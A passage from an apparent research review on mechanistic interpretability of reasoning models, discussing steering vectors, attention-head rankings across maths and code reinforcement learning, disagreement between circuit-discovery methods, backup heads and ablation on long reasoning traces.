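3. Let the base model write an answer. Where the two models disagree about the next token, use the reasoning model's activations to pick a category, and add that category's vector to the base model.

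For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models on three maths benchmarks, while steering only 5–12% of tokens. For four models trained to imitate a stronger model, it recovered about 11%. When the category was chosen at random, recovery in two of the reinforcement-learning models fell to 20–28%, and with random vectors it was negative.

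The weak result for the imitating models suggests that the method's gains don't come mainly from anything the base model may have learned while the vectors were trained. Two 32B models started from nearly the same MATH500 score and finished within two points of each other, but the method recovered 60% of the gap for the one trained by reinforcement learning and 15% for the one trained by imitation.

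Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has. This makes it likely that training acts on gates, but doesn't show that maths and code gates lead to the same mechanism. All three of their benchmarks tested maths, and the team acknowledges that its categories are biased towards maths.

Their method could test the gated hypothesis quite directly by training the vectors on maths answers only, then using the code expert to determine when to apply them to programming problems. If these vectors recover nearly as much of the code expert's gain as vectors trained on code do, the two domains probably use common mechanisms with different triggers.

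Some triggers may be as simple as an opening word. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), forcing Qwen3-4B-Base to open its answer with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning on AIME problems. If both experts learn such an opening, they share a trigger that has little to do with checking, so all the models' answers should start with the same words.

### Comparisons across reinforcement-learning domains

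No published study seems to have ablated the same checking components in a maths expert, a code expert and their merge. The nearest comparison across domains is *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which ranked attention heads by the size of the training gradient for maths, coding and instruction following. The rankings were similar across domains, though less similar than rankings from different samples of one domain.

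A large gradient shows that changing a head would help, but it doesn't show that the head does the same job in both domains. Training can also improve the model without changing the highest-ranked heads. Training only the top half of the heads raised Qwen3-4B's maths score from 42.4% to 56.9%, and training only the bottom half raised it to 50.8%.

They also trained one set of heads on one domain, then a separate set on the next. Resetting the first set to its original weights removed much of the first domain's gain but left the second domain's performance intact. This doesn't establish that the domains use parallel circuits, because the training method confined their changes to separate heads. The reset heads also still worked as they had in the base model, so both domains could still depend on them. Ablating those heads would test whether they do.

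### Different methods find different circuits

The circuit found depends on the method used to find it, which is the most serious objection to this kind of evidence. Li and Subramani compared two common methods that estimate patching effects from gradients. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, whereas the circuits that one method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Someone who used a different method for each expert could mistake a difference between methods for a difference between maths and code.

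The choice of texts matters as much. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) report in *Thinking Sparks!* that training creates new reasoning heads, with fewer and less stable ones under GRPO than under supervised fine-tuning. This seems to conflict with the idea that training reuses existing circuits. But the researchers searched for heads in each model using openings typical of its own answers, such as "To determine" for the base model and "Okay, so" for the reasoning model, so some of the new heads may respond to the style of the opening.

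Tie-breaking can change how much two models' circuits appear to overlap. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied small models that predict steps in formal proofs. Two models' lists of top heads overlapped heavily when a fixed rule chose among equally scored heads, but much less when the choice was random.

One reply is to give more weight to the effects of ablation than to overlap between lists of components. Sheng and Fu disabled the components that one of their reinforcement-learning models used for multi-rule proofs but not for single-rule proofs. Accuracy fell on the multi-rule proofs and stayed mostly intact on the single-rule ones. A maths–code result would be more convincing if ablating the components found by either method had the same pattern of effects on texts not used in the search.

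### Backup components

Ablation can also miss a component when another one takes over. Suppose either of two heads is enough to catch an error. Accuracy is 90% with both working, 90% with either one off, and 50% with both off. Testing one head at a time would suggest that neither matters.

Prakash and colleagues account for backup heads by measuring a head's contribution after disabling some of the others. In the example, the second head contributes nothing while the first works, but without the first it raises accuracy from 50% to 90%. They started with 90 heads and used this test to remove only the 18 that added less than 1% even with others disabled. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used a shortcut that may miss some backups.

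In a merged model, the code checker could act as a backup for the maths checker. If disabling either one does no harm but disabling both stops the model from checking equations, the domains have two checkers that can replace each other. That result fits none of the three hypotheses neatly. Repeating the ablations in each expert would show whether the backup existed before the merge.

Ablation results on small benchmarks need the same caution as merge scores. When Park and colleagues disabled the supposed reasoning heads in a 7B model, its AIME 2024 score rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. Those heads might have been lowering the score, but the difference is only four problems.

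### Long reasoning traces

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. If a patch changes one early word, everything after it can differ, and the two runs no longer line up. The simplest solution is to make every model read the same finished text, as *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) does with the first 2,048 tokens of each answer. It traces a change made by reinforcement learning to attention heads that attend to an empty thinking section placed before the answer. Only five to seven heads in each model gave that section at least 10% of their attention, so the search could narrow to a few components even with long answers.

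Once the short tests have identified a checker, it makes sense to switch it off while the merged model writes complete answers, because having the model read a fixed text can't show whether it would have noticed an error and recovered by itself. Half the problems can begin with a partial solution that contains a deliberate mistake, and the other half with the same solution without the mistake. Researchers can then count how often the model corrects the mistake in maths and in code, and how often it changes a step that was already right.
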